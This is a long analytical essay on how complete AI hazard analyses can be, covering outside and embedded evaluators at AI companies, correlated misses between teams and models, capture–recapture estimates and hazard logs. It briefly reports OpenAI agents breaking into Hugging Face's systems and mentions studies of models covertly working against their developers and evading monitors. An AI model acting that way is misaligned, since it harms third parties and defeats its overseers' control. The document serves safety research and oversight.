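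Developers acknowledge that they need other people's ideas. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that no single research team can explore every productive idea for an evaluation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and new ways to probe a system. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings.

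There is little direct evidence on how well experts foresee what models will do. Emergent misalignment surprised specialists, and after about a year Microsoft's red team had to revise its predictions of how AI agents would fail.

Experts also make the opposite mistake. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimated the length of real research task that AI could complete. Naam relies on internal data released by OpenAI and Google, and uses little from Anthropic. He says that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, though he credits the same forecasters with being stunningly accurate in many other cases. These were forecasts of ability, not of hazards. An exaggerated forecast may lead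 a team to list a hazard that does not yet exist, which wastes effort but leaves no gap in the list, whereas a surprise like emergent misalignment means that the list was incomplete.

### Evaluators from outside the company

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The outside teams choose their own methods within agreed areas, which for GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

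Government institutes do similar work. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes as well as private laboratories, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Government institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, though not for funding.

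A short test just before release can cover very little of a hazard list. In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment (METR, 2026). It had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. METR evaluated whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and it states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

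Even a thorough test of the finished model can come too late. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot see.

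Three researchers from METR and Redwood investigated the attack at OpenAI. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says their work on site was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. Evaluators can therefore feel pressure even if the developer doesn't pay them.

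### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access". The two companies then disagreed with evaluators about publishing their reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

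Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's staff had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. A month later OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organisation's conditions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

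| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
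| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three can tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. In its first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

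METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The staff had seen a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The danger in dispute was already on Anthropic's list, so the review is better evidence that METR is free to dissent than that it can find new hazards.

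The arrangements at OpenAI have drawn more criticism. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She valued such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees know what happens on an ordinary day, as operators do in a HAZOP. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

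Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors with permission to interview employees could still not hear about the hazards those employees know of.

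There is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture sees how businesses use AI, so it can contribute something close to an operator's viewpoint, but its business also includes helping clients deploy AI.

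An assessor's brief affects completeness as much as access does. Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers, a hazard OpenAI had already listed. Confirming all four would not show whether the list is missing a different hazard. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is more open. It covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will review the scope of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it may notice a kind of behaviour that no test covers.

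### AI models as hazard analysts

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much material to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their report says they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or "missing key details".

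Omissions are the most serious problem for a completeness claim. Carlucci and colleagues checked the loss scenarios that a language model wrote for their STPA. A check like this improves the list because engineers can remove false findings, but it doesn't show what the model left out. To measure that, somebody would have to compare the model's scenarios with a list that people had made separately for the same system.

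AI analysts also make a completed HAZOP table weaker evidence about the process. When people filled in the table, 840 completed cells suggested that a team had spent some time on each deviation. A language model can fill all 840 with plausible causes in a few minutes, so a safety case that reports a full table also needs to record who or what filled it.

A language model may make the same mistakes as another language model that it analyses, whereas its mistakes when analysing a chemical plant have nothing to do with how the plant works. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so even models from rival companies may have learned from many of the same pages. Suppose a popular parenting site gives the wrong interval between doses of paracetamol, and an assistant repeats it. A second model that learned from the same site may miss the error, whereas a pharmacist would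 notice it. The second model may also fail to suggest the hazard in advance if few people have written about it.

Sometimes the two models are even more closely related, as when Betley and colleagues used a copy of GPT-4o to score answers from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. The copy could recognise extreme answers, but it would be poor at detecting subtler faults that all the models shared. A developer that uses its own model to look for hazards has also trained the analyst, and so has influenced what the analyst treats as a hazard.

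Evaluators can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer and giving it reliable reference works to check answers against. They can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts in which the agents found no problem. If people read 200 of these and find a problem in 6, roughly 3 per cent of the transcripts that the agents passed contain a problem, not counting any that the human readers also missed.

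## Using several methods or teams, and the hazards all of them miss

When people reread a sample of the transcripts that AI agents have passed, they add a second search to the first. Safety cases for conventional systems often use the same argument. The developer reports that engineers used both HAZOP and FMEA, or that a separate team repeated the analysis, and argues that a hazard would be missing from the list only if both searches missed it.

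A second search helps less if it tends to miss the same hazards as the first. Suppose two teams each find 70 per cent of a system's hazards. If the hazards one team misses are no harder than the rest for the other team to find, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If both teams miss the same hazards, they still miss 30 per cent.

Earlier studies include a case near each extreme. At the Danish distillation unit, the analysis of operator actions found most of what HAZOP had missed, because it covered steps that the HAZOP team had no documents for. The eight HAZOP teams in Mukharror and colleagues' study all worked from the same drawing, and on average each missed about 71 per cent of the 54 reference scenarios. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed about 6 per cent of the scenarios (0.708⁸), or about three, but they all missed at least 18.

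We can write this as a formula. Let *a* be the probability that one team finds a particular hazard, and *b* the probability that the other team finds it. Both vary from hazard to hazard. If the teams work separately, the share of hazards that both miss is, on average,

(1 − E[*a*]) × (1 − E[*b*]) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where E means the average over all the hazards and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive when the hazards that one team finds easy tend to be easy for the other too, and negative when each team is strong where the other is weak. A safety case that simply multiplies the two miss rates takes the covariance to be zero.

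### Two contractors and one requirement

Companies rarely pay for two separate hazard analyses of the same product. But the UK Ministry of Defence sometimes funds two contractors to develop competing designs, and Caseley and colleagues used one such competition to compare the contractors' hazard logs. The equipment was a medium-sized purchase, to be fitted to a mobile platform on land. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. They also recorded similar hours, 344 and 350, on three related tasks: drawing up the preliminary hazard list, setting the safety criteria, and documenting the results in the first safety case.

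An independent safety auditor compared the two logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor, who had not seen those results, compared them again at the end. Each had to judge which entries described the same hazard. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" were close enough to match, although the second could also cover noise that reveals a position to an enemy. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, where the other listed only "Human error". Some hazards appeared in only one log, such as excessive vibration in one and inadequate ventilation in the other.

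To estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed, Caseley and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals, called capture–recapture. A biologist catches *N*₁ animals, tags them and lets them go. Later she catches *N*₂ animals and finds that *N*₁₂ of them have tags. If tagged animals are as easy to catch as any others, the tagged share of her second catch should be about the same as the tagged share of the whole population, so *N*₁₂/*N*₂ = *N*₁/*N*. Rearranging gives the estimated population:

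*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

For hazards, one contractor's list plays the part of the tagged animals and the other's list is the second catch.

| | Halfway, with optional extras | Halfway, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
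| Contractor 1's apparent detection rate | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's apparent detection rate | 48% | 49% | 87.5% |

The optional extras were possible equipment enhancements, which the project later abandoned. A contractor's apparent detection rate is the length of its list divided by the estimated total, which equals the share of the other contractor's hazards that it also found. By the same formula, the estimated number of hazards that neither contractor found is the number only contractor 1 listed times the number only contractor 2 listed, divided by the number both listed. At the end this is 5 × 6 / 35, or less than one hazard.

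Caseley and colleagues found the final figures very encouraging and thought the two analyses had probably matured. Drawing also on other work, they suggest that finding 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early in a project may not be unreasonable. The comparison was useful even without an estimate, because the ministry could tell the winning contractor about some hazards the contractor might have left out.

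Caseley and colleagues caution that capture–recapture requires the two analyses to be independent and all hazards to be equally easy to find. If one team lists 30 hazards, another lists 20, and all 20 are among the 30, the formula gives a total of 30, so the first team appears to have found every hazard. But the second team may have done a cursory job and noted only the easy ones. They also say that judging whether two hazards match is subjective, that they studied a single case, and that people should treat such measures only as indicators.

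There are two more reasons to be cautious about the figures in the table. Without the optional extras, the estimated total fell from 67.5 to 46.9 during the phase. The equipment is unlikely to have lost almost a third of its hazards, though the contractors may have merged entries or changed their designs. The rise in shared hazards from 22 to 35 could also partly reflect the change of auditor. If a stricter auditor had accepted only 30 matches at the end, the estimate would have been 54.7.

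The contractors were also designing different equipment, so a hazard could exist in one design and not in the other. Caseley and colleagues say this could explain some of the discrepancy between the logs. Where it does, the formula counts a contractor as having missed a hazard that was never in that contractor's design, and the estimated total is too high.

The two contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. Their ratings differed by one grade for seven hazards and by two grades for three. For the other two, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic, a difference of three grades. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But the completeness claim covers significant hazards, so a team that wrongly lists a catastrophic hazard as negligible has in effect missed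 it.

### Hazards that are hard for everyone

Caseley and colleagues' warning about easy hazards can be made exact. Suppose a system has *N* hazards, and the two teams find each one with probabilities *a* and *b* as before. On average one team finds *N* × E[*a*] hazards, the other finds *N* × E[*b*], and both find *N* × E[*ab*]. If we put these into the capture–recapture formula and use the fact that E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*), the estimate tends to

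*N* / (1 + Cov(*a*, *b*) / (E[*a*]E[*b*]))

When the covariance is zero, the estimate equals the true number of hazards. When hazards that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, the estimate is too low.

The error can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has 100 hazards, 60 familiar and 40 novel. Each team finds each familiar hazard with probability 0.9 and each novel hazard with probability 0.05.

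| | Familiar | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the system | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Each team finds | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Both teams find | 48.6 | 0.1 | 48.7 |
| Neither team finds | 0.6 | 36.1 | 36.7 |

Each team has found 56 per cent of the hazards, and about 37 hazards are on neither list. Someone who sees only the two lists would estimate the total as 56 × 56 / 48.7, or about 64, and would conclude that each team had found 87 per cent of the hazards and that only about one was missing from the combined list.

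The 87 per cent is almost the same as the final detection rates in the defence study. The contractors' lists could therefore have agreed just as well whether or not they had missed a third of their hazards, though the match is no evidence that they had. In the extreme case where nobody can find the novel hazards, the estimate is 60 whether the system has 40 of them or 400.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose there are 50 electrical hazards and 50 chemical ones, and one team knows electrical hazards while the other knows chemical ones. Each team finds 90 per cent of the kind it knows and 30 per cent of the other kind. Each then finds 60 hazards, 27 of which both teams find, so the estimated total is 133. Together they have found 93 of the 100, more than the 84 they would be expected to find if each had a 60 per cent chance of finding any given hazard. Because the teams know different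 things, they find fewer of the same hazards, which raises both the estimate and the number they find together.

Low overlap between two teams' hazard lists shows that each team missed hazards the other found, provided the hazards are real and apply to both designs. High overlap is much harder to interpret, because it can mean either that both lists are nearly complete or that both teams found the same easy hazards.

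Other users of capture–recapture have the same problem. HRDAG (2015), a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, writes that lists of homicides tend to emphasise well-known victims who were killed in daylight, in cities and in front of people motivated to report the killings. Two lists can therefore agree closely on these victims while both omit people killed at night in the countryside.

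In software, researchers can sometimes check the estimate against the true number. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), using data from real inspections of requirements documents whose number of defects was known. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but it also needs at least four inspectors. The defence study had only two contractors, as do most projects that get a second analysis.

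### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have measured shared failures more directly than safety analysts have. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nancy Leveson later developed STPA.

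Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

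About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One was in a check of whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson describe this as an incomplete analysis of the cases, and do not think the specification was to blame. The mistake resembles several analysts forgetting the same hazard.

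Differences in background did not prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may catch the random slips one person makes but miss the misunderstandings many people share. If the second explanation also applies to hazard analysis, a team that reviews its list carefully will remove many individual oversights, and those that remain will disproportionately be ones a second team shares.

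Knight and Leveson tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique still objected, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical work similarly showed that we can't assume versions fail independently, because they all come from one specification that some people may misread in the same way. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis and argued that varying how teams develop the software may make the combined system more reliable. Teams that deliberately use different methods are trying to lower the covariance in the formula for shared misses, and could even make it negative.

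It is also hard to prove that two very reliable versions fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is too rare to check by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at these levels of reliability. Hazard analysts have a similar problem, because to measure directly what two teams both missed, they would need a list of hazards that neither team has found.

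Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faults concerned the same two conditions. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which is different for a long, flat triangle. Programs written in different languages often failed in the same way. Of 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

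Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the errors of the rare bad program, but not mistakes that two members of a group shared.

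Teams that look for hazards can do better than a majority vote by pooling their lists. A hazard that only one of three teams found stays on the combined list, whereas a majority vote would drop it. But the combined list also contains every team's false alarms, which somebody has to check.

### Safety arguments with two legs

A safety case can use different kinds of evidence in the same way, by giving two separate arguments, which safety engineers call legs, for one claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second leg should add to an expert's confidence. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The testing leg is a long run of tests without a failure, and the verification leg is a demonstration that the system meets its specification.

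The testing leg depends on an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each result is correct, and the verification leg depends on a specification. Either may be wrong. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may well be wrong too, because the people who built the oracle probably read the specification.

Littlewood and Wright measure doubt as the probability that the claim is false, given the evidence. With one plausible set of beliefs, the doubt was 0.12 with either the testing leg or the verification leg alone, and 0.045 with both. Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.014, about a third of the correct figure. With other beliefs, the doubt was 0.12 with verification alone and 0.074 with testing alone, and combining them reduced it only to 0.062.

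Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second leg can lower confidence. They assume, pessimistically, that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification. A system checked against a correct one might fail, so a pass makes it somewhat more likely that the specification is wrong. If the specification and the oracle are nearly always right or wrong together, the pass also makes the test results less trustworthy, and the expert ends up slightly less confident than she was with testing alone. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts assess real systems.

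For hazard lists, the system description has the same role as the specification. If a HAZOP team and an FMEA team both work from a drawing that leaves out the drain valves, both can finish their tables without considering the valves, even though a developer may present the two methods as two legs of an argument for completeness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that high confidence in a case for an advanced AI system would be very hard to reach, and raises the use of several diverse sub-arguments as one way to improve confidence. By Littlewood and Wright's reasoning, the improvement would depend on how many assumptions the sub-arguments shared.

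### Shared misses in AI

Teams that look for hazards in general-purpose models can miss the same ones for several reasons. Many start from the same published lists of risks and failure modes. Outsiders read the same system cards and safety frameworks, so they share any gap in what companies publish. The three methods that Carlucci and colleagues applied to one imaginary company shared gaps in the same way. Auditors who use Petri with its default seeds begin with the same scenarios. Analysts also increasingly ask a language model to suggest hazards, so two teams with no contact may be consulting the same assistant.

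Using assistants from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors less than we might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong would have picked the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time on average. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, but two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

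Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A model that checks another model's hazard analysis could likewise approve the omission of a hazard that it would have left out too.

Predicting events is closer to hazard identification than answering exam questions is, because no one can look up the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors makes the typical error only about 8 per cent smaller than a single forecast's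 if the errors correlate at 0.77, compared with about 32 per cent smaller if they correlate at 0.2.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages to examine which changes make models fail differently. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was 24 per cent. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

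They also tried three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional or creative solutions, but the choice made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. An analyst who asks the same model for hazards three times, telling it to be more imaginative each time, may therefore get differently worded lists with much the same gaps.

The studies disagree on whether better models will help. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample had failure patterns that differed more from those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. Most of the models studied are also some way behind the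 best current ones. None of these studies asked models to list a system's hazards, so we can only infer that they would miss similar ones.

### Making the searches differ

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out how redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to keep the failures separate. A safety manager can plan a second hazard analysis in the same way, by asking what the first team was likely to miss.

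In the illustration with 100 hazards, one ordinary team finds 56. A second team like it also finds 56, but only 7.3 of them are new. Suppose the manager instead asks the second team to look only for novel hazards, and it finds 30 per cent of them. It lists 12 hazards, of which 11.4 are new. By the usual measures, this analysis would look poor because its list is short and barely overlaps with the first team's, but it adds more to the combined list than the ordinary second team does.

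The manager can get a second team to look in new places by giving it different source material. If the first team used the design documents of a medicine assistant, the second could use recordings of parents trying it, or interviews with pharmacists who take calls from confused parents. Parents and pharmacists may know that parents share one bottle between two children, which no design document mentions. The second team adds less if it only applies a new method to the same description, or if it only brings in new people who learned from the same incidents and checklists as the first team.

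Independence also depends on timing. If the second team reads the first team's list before it starts, it will probably spend much of its time on those hazards. The manager can ask each team to finish and date its list before anybody compares them. She can also have each team record the published lists, documents and language models it used. If both teams began with the same taxonomy and the same language model, a reviewer can then give their agreement less weight.

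Researchers can test how much two teams' misses coincide by planting flaws in a model and having the teams search for them separately. Suppose the researchers plant 20 flaws, each team finds 8, and 7 of those are the same. Together the teams have found 9 and missed 11, whereas independent teams with the same success rates would have missed about 7. Capture–recapture would estimate the total at 8 × 8 / 7, or about 9, and so suggest that hardly any flaws remained, which the researchers know is wrong because they planted 20. A safety case that reported such a trial would give a reviewer better evidence about the covariance than a statement that the teams worked independently, though flaws that nobody planted may be harder to find.

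## Hazard logs for systems that change after release

After two teams have combined their lists, engineers keep the result up to date in a hazard log, a running record of a system's hazards and what people have done about each one. Unlike AI incident databases, a log includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Safety cases often cite the log as evidence that the team kept looking for hazards after its first analysis.

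### One entry from opening to closure

The sample form in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), written for airports and air traffic services, has more than twenty fields. They cover who identified the hazard and when, what it could lead to, how likely and severe that is, and who will act on it and by when. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) recommends also recording the sequence of events from hazard to accident, with a reference to the full analysis.

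Suppose the company with the medicine assistant keeps a log. One entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | On opening, 3 March | On closure, 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MA-014 | MA-014 |
| Hazard | The assistant treats a child's weight in pounds as kilograms | Unchanged |
| Identified by | A pharmacist, at a workshop | Unchanged |
| Causes | The parent leaves out the unit | The parent leaves out the unit, or the assistant loses track of it |
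| Severity | Severe: the dose is 2.2 times too large | Unchanged |
| Controls | Proposed: the assistant asks for the unit | In place: the assistant asks for the unit, and a separate program blocks any dose above the maximum for the child's age |
| Owner | Product team, by 30 April | Product team |
| Evidence | None | Test of 2,000 conversations with model version 3; test of the blocking program |
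| Status | Open | Closed |

On 20 April the product team reports that the assistant now asks for the unit. The entry stays open because the ministry recommends closing an entry only after somebody has confirmed that all the controls work. A tester finds that the assistant asks for the unit but sometimes forgets the answer twenty messages later. The entry is closed only after the team adds the second control and the tester repeats the test.

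Under the ministry's procedure, one administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else can only read them. The administrator answers to the contractor's safety engineer or the ministry's safety manager, and a safety committee regularly reviews unresolved entries. This protects the log from careless changes, but an engineer with a concern has to persuade the administrator to record it.

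Nobody may delete an entry. If a hazard proves irrelevant, the administrator closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the reason. This rule matters for completeness because teams do dismiss real hazards. At the Danish distillation unit, an entry recording why the HAZOP team was not worried about a frozen condenser would have given the operators something to check when the water ran cold. The rule doesn't ensure that the reasons are good. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a hazard log, but a fire still destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006.

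### When to look again

The ministry wants the log updated when an analysis or a change in the design, procedures or surroundings reveals a hazard, when a relevant incident happens, including during testing, and when new information appears about an existing entry. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), from Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, adds a deficiency in a control and the end of a fixed interval as reasons to look for hazards again. NOPSEMA also wants operators to look for hazards before they make a change, while they can still cancel it.

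The UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts that a simple one-for-one replacement of equipment may need less analysis if it adds no hazards and makes no existing ones more frequent. But it warns that even simple equipment changes may introduce new behaviours, so someone has to check that a replacement meets these conditions before reducing the analysis.

### What a log adds to the completeness claim

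A hazard log lets a reviewer trace decisions. She can check that a row from a HAZOP worksheet became an entry, or read the test report behind a closed entry. These checks support the premise that the team followed its process, but not the premise that the process was likely to find the hazards.

The dates also show whether the search continued. If the medicine assistant's log has forty entries from the month before launch and none from the two years since, the company probably stopped looking for hazards. Regular later entries show that somebody was still adding them, but not how hard anyone searched.

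Finally, a reviewer can count new entries over time. Safety teams like to see this number fall, because it suggests that few hazards remain, but it also falls when people search less. Suppose two teams have logs with the same numbers of new entries:

| Quarter | New entries, each team | Team A's hours of search | Team A's entries per 100 hours | Team B's hours of search | Team B's entries per 100 hours |
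|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 400 | 6 | 400 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 400 | 3 | 200 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 400 | 1.5 | 100 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 0.75 | 50 | 6 |

Team A is finding less for the same effort. If its count keeps halving, it will add only about three more entries. Team B finds as much per hour as it did at the start, so its falling count is no evidence that hazards are running out. A reviewer can tell the two apart only if somebody recorded the hours, and the civil aviation form has no field for hours. The ministry does want the log to capture the inputs and outputs of each analysis session, so the log should also include sessions where the team found nothing, with the length, the method and the people present.

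Even Team A's curve covers only the hazards that the team's search method can find. Four searches like those in the illustration with 60 familiar hazards and 40 hard-to-find novel ones would add about 56, 7, 2 and 2 entries to the log. The log would look nearly finished, but about 33 of the 100 hazards would still be missing, almost all of them novel.

NOPSEMA similarly notes that if an earlier study found no hazards, the study may have been poor, somebody may have screened hazards out on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since.

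An increase in the number of entries in a hazard log can be a good sign. If the company starts reading its users' complaints and adds fifteen entries in a month, the log is more complete and the assistant is no more dangerous than before.

### What changes after a model's release

An offshore platform changes when its operator modifies it, and the operator normally knows about the change. An AI system can also change because a customer retrains the model, or because users learn how to make it do more. Each kind of change undermines the evidence behind different entries in the hazard log.

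| Change | Entries to reopen | Who knows that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Those whose evidence came from testing the old version | The developer |
| The system gets new tools or permissions | Those closed because the model could only give advice | Whoever granted them |
| People give it longer tasks | Those that rely on a person checking each step, or on a low error rate per step | The users, and the developer if it measures usage |
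| Somebody discovers better prompts | Those closed because testers could not get the model to do something | Perhaps only the discoverer |
| Another company fine-tunes the model | Those that rely on the model's trained refusals or habits | That company |

The risk from longer tasks is easy to underestimate because it can grow without any change to the software. Suppose an agent takes a harmful step once in a thousand steps, independently each time. The chance of at least one harmful step is about 1 per cent over a ten-step task and about 63 per cent over a thousand steps. A hazard log entry that was closed based on the 1 per cent figure needs to be reopened well before people start setting thousand-step tasks.

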